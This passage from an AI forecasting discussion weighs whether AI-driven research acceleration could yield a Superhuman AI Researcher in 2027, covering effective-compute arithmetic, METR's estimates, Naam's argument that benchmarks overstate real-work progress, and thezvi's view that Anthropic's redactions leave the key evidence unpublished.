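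On the model's scale, each tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of index points. If software normally provides half of the growth in effective compute, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed for 2024, it must improve 2.4 times as fast for AI to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast without adding chips. In the December model's example with a compute weight of 0.7, coding help alone would have to be worth about 1,200 times as many coders to achieve this. The modelers had estimated 1.8 times as many at the start of 2026.

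If METR's estimate is right, AI must be helping with much more than coding, or scarce compute must limit research less than the example assumes. The scores could also exaggerate the speedup. Most of the tests have clear goals and answers that are easy to check, and companies may make faster progress on such tests than on research.

Naam takes this last view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. His data come from different companies than METR's, so Anthropic could be an exception. But if the results differ because tests differ from real work, forecasts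 based on the index will be too early.

Thezvi is less confident than the forecasters and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The evidence needed to settle the question exists but isn't public. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version, citing trade secrets. METR also reports no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Anthropic redacted that analysis too, so outside forecasters can't use it to revise σ, λ or β.
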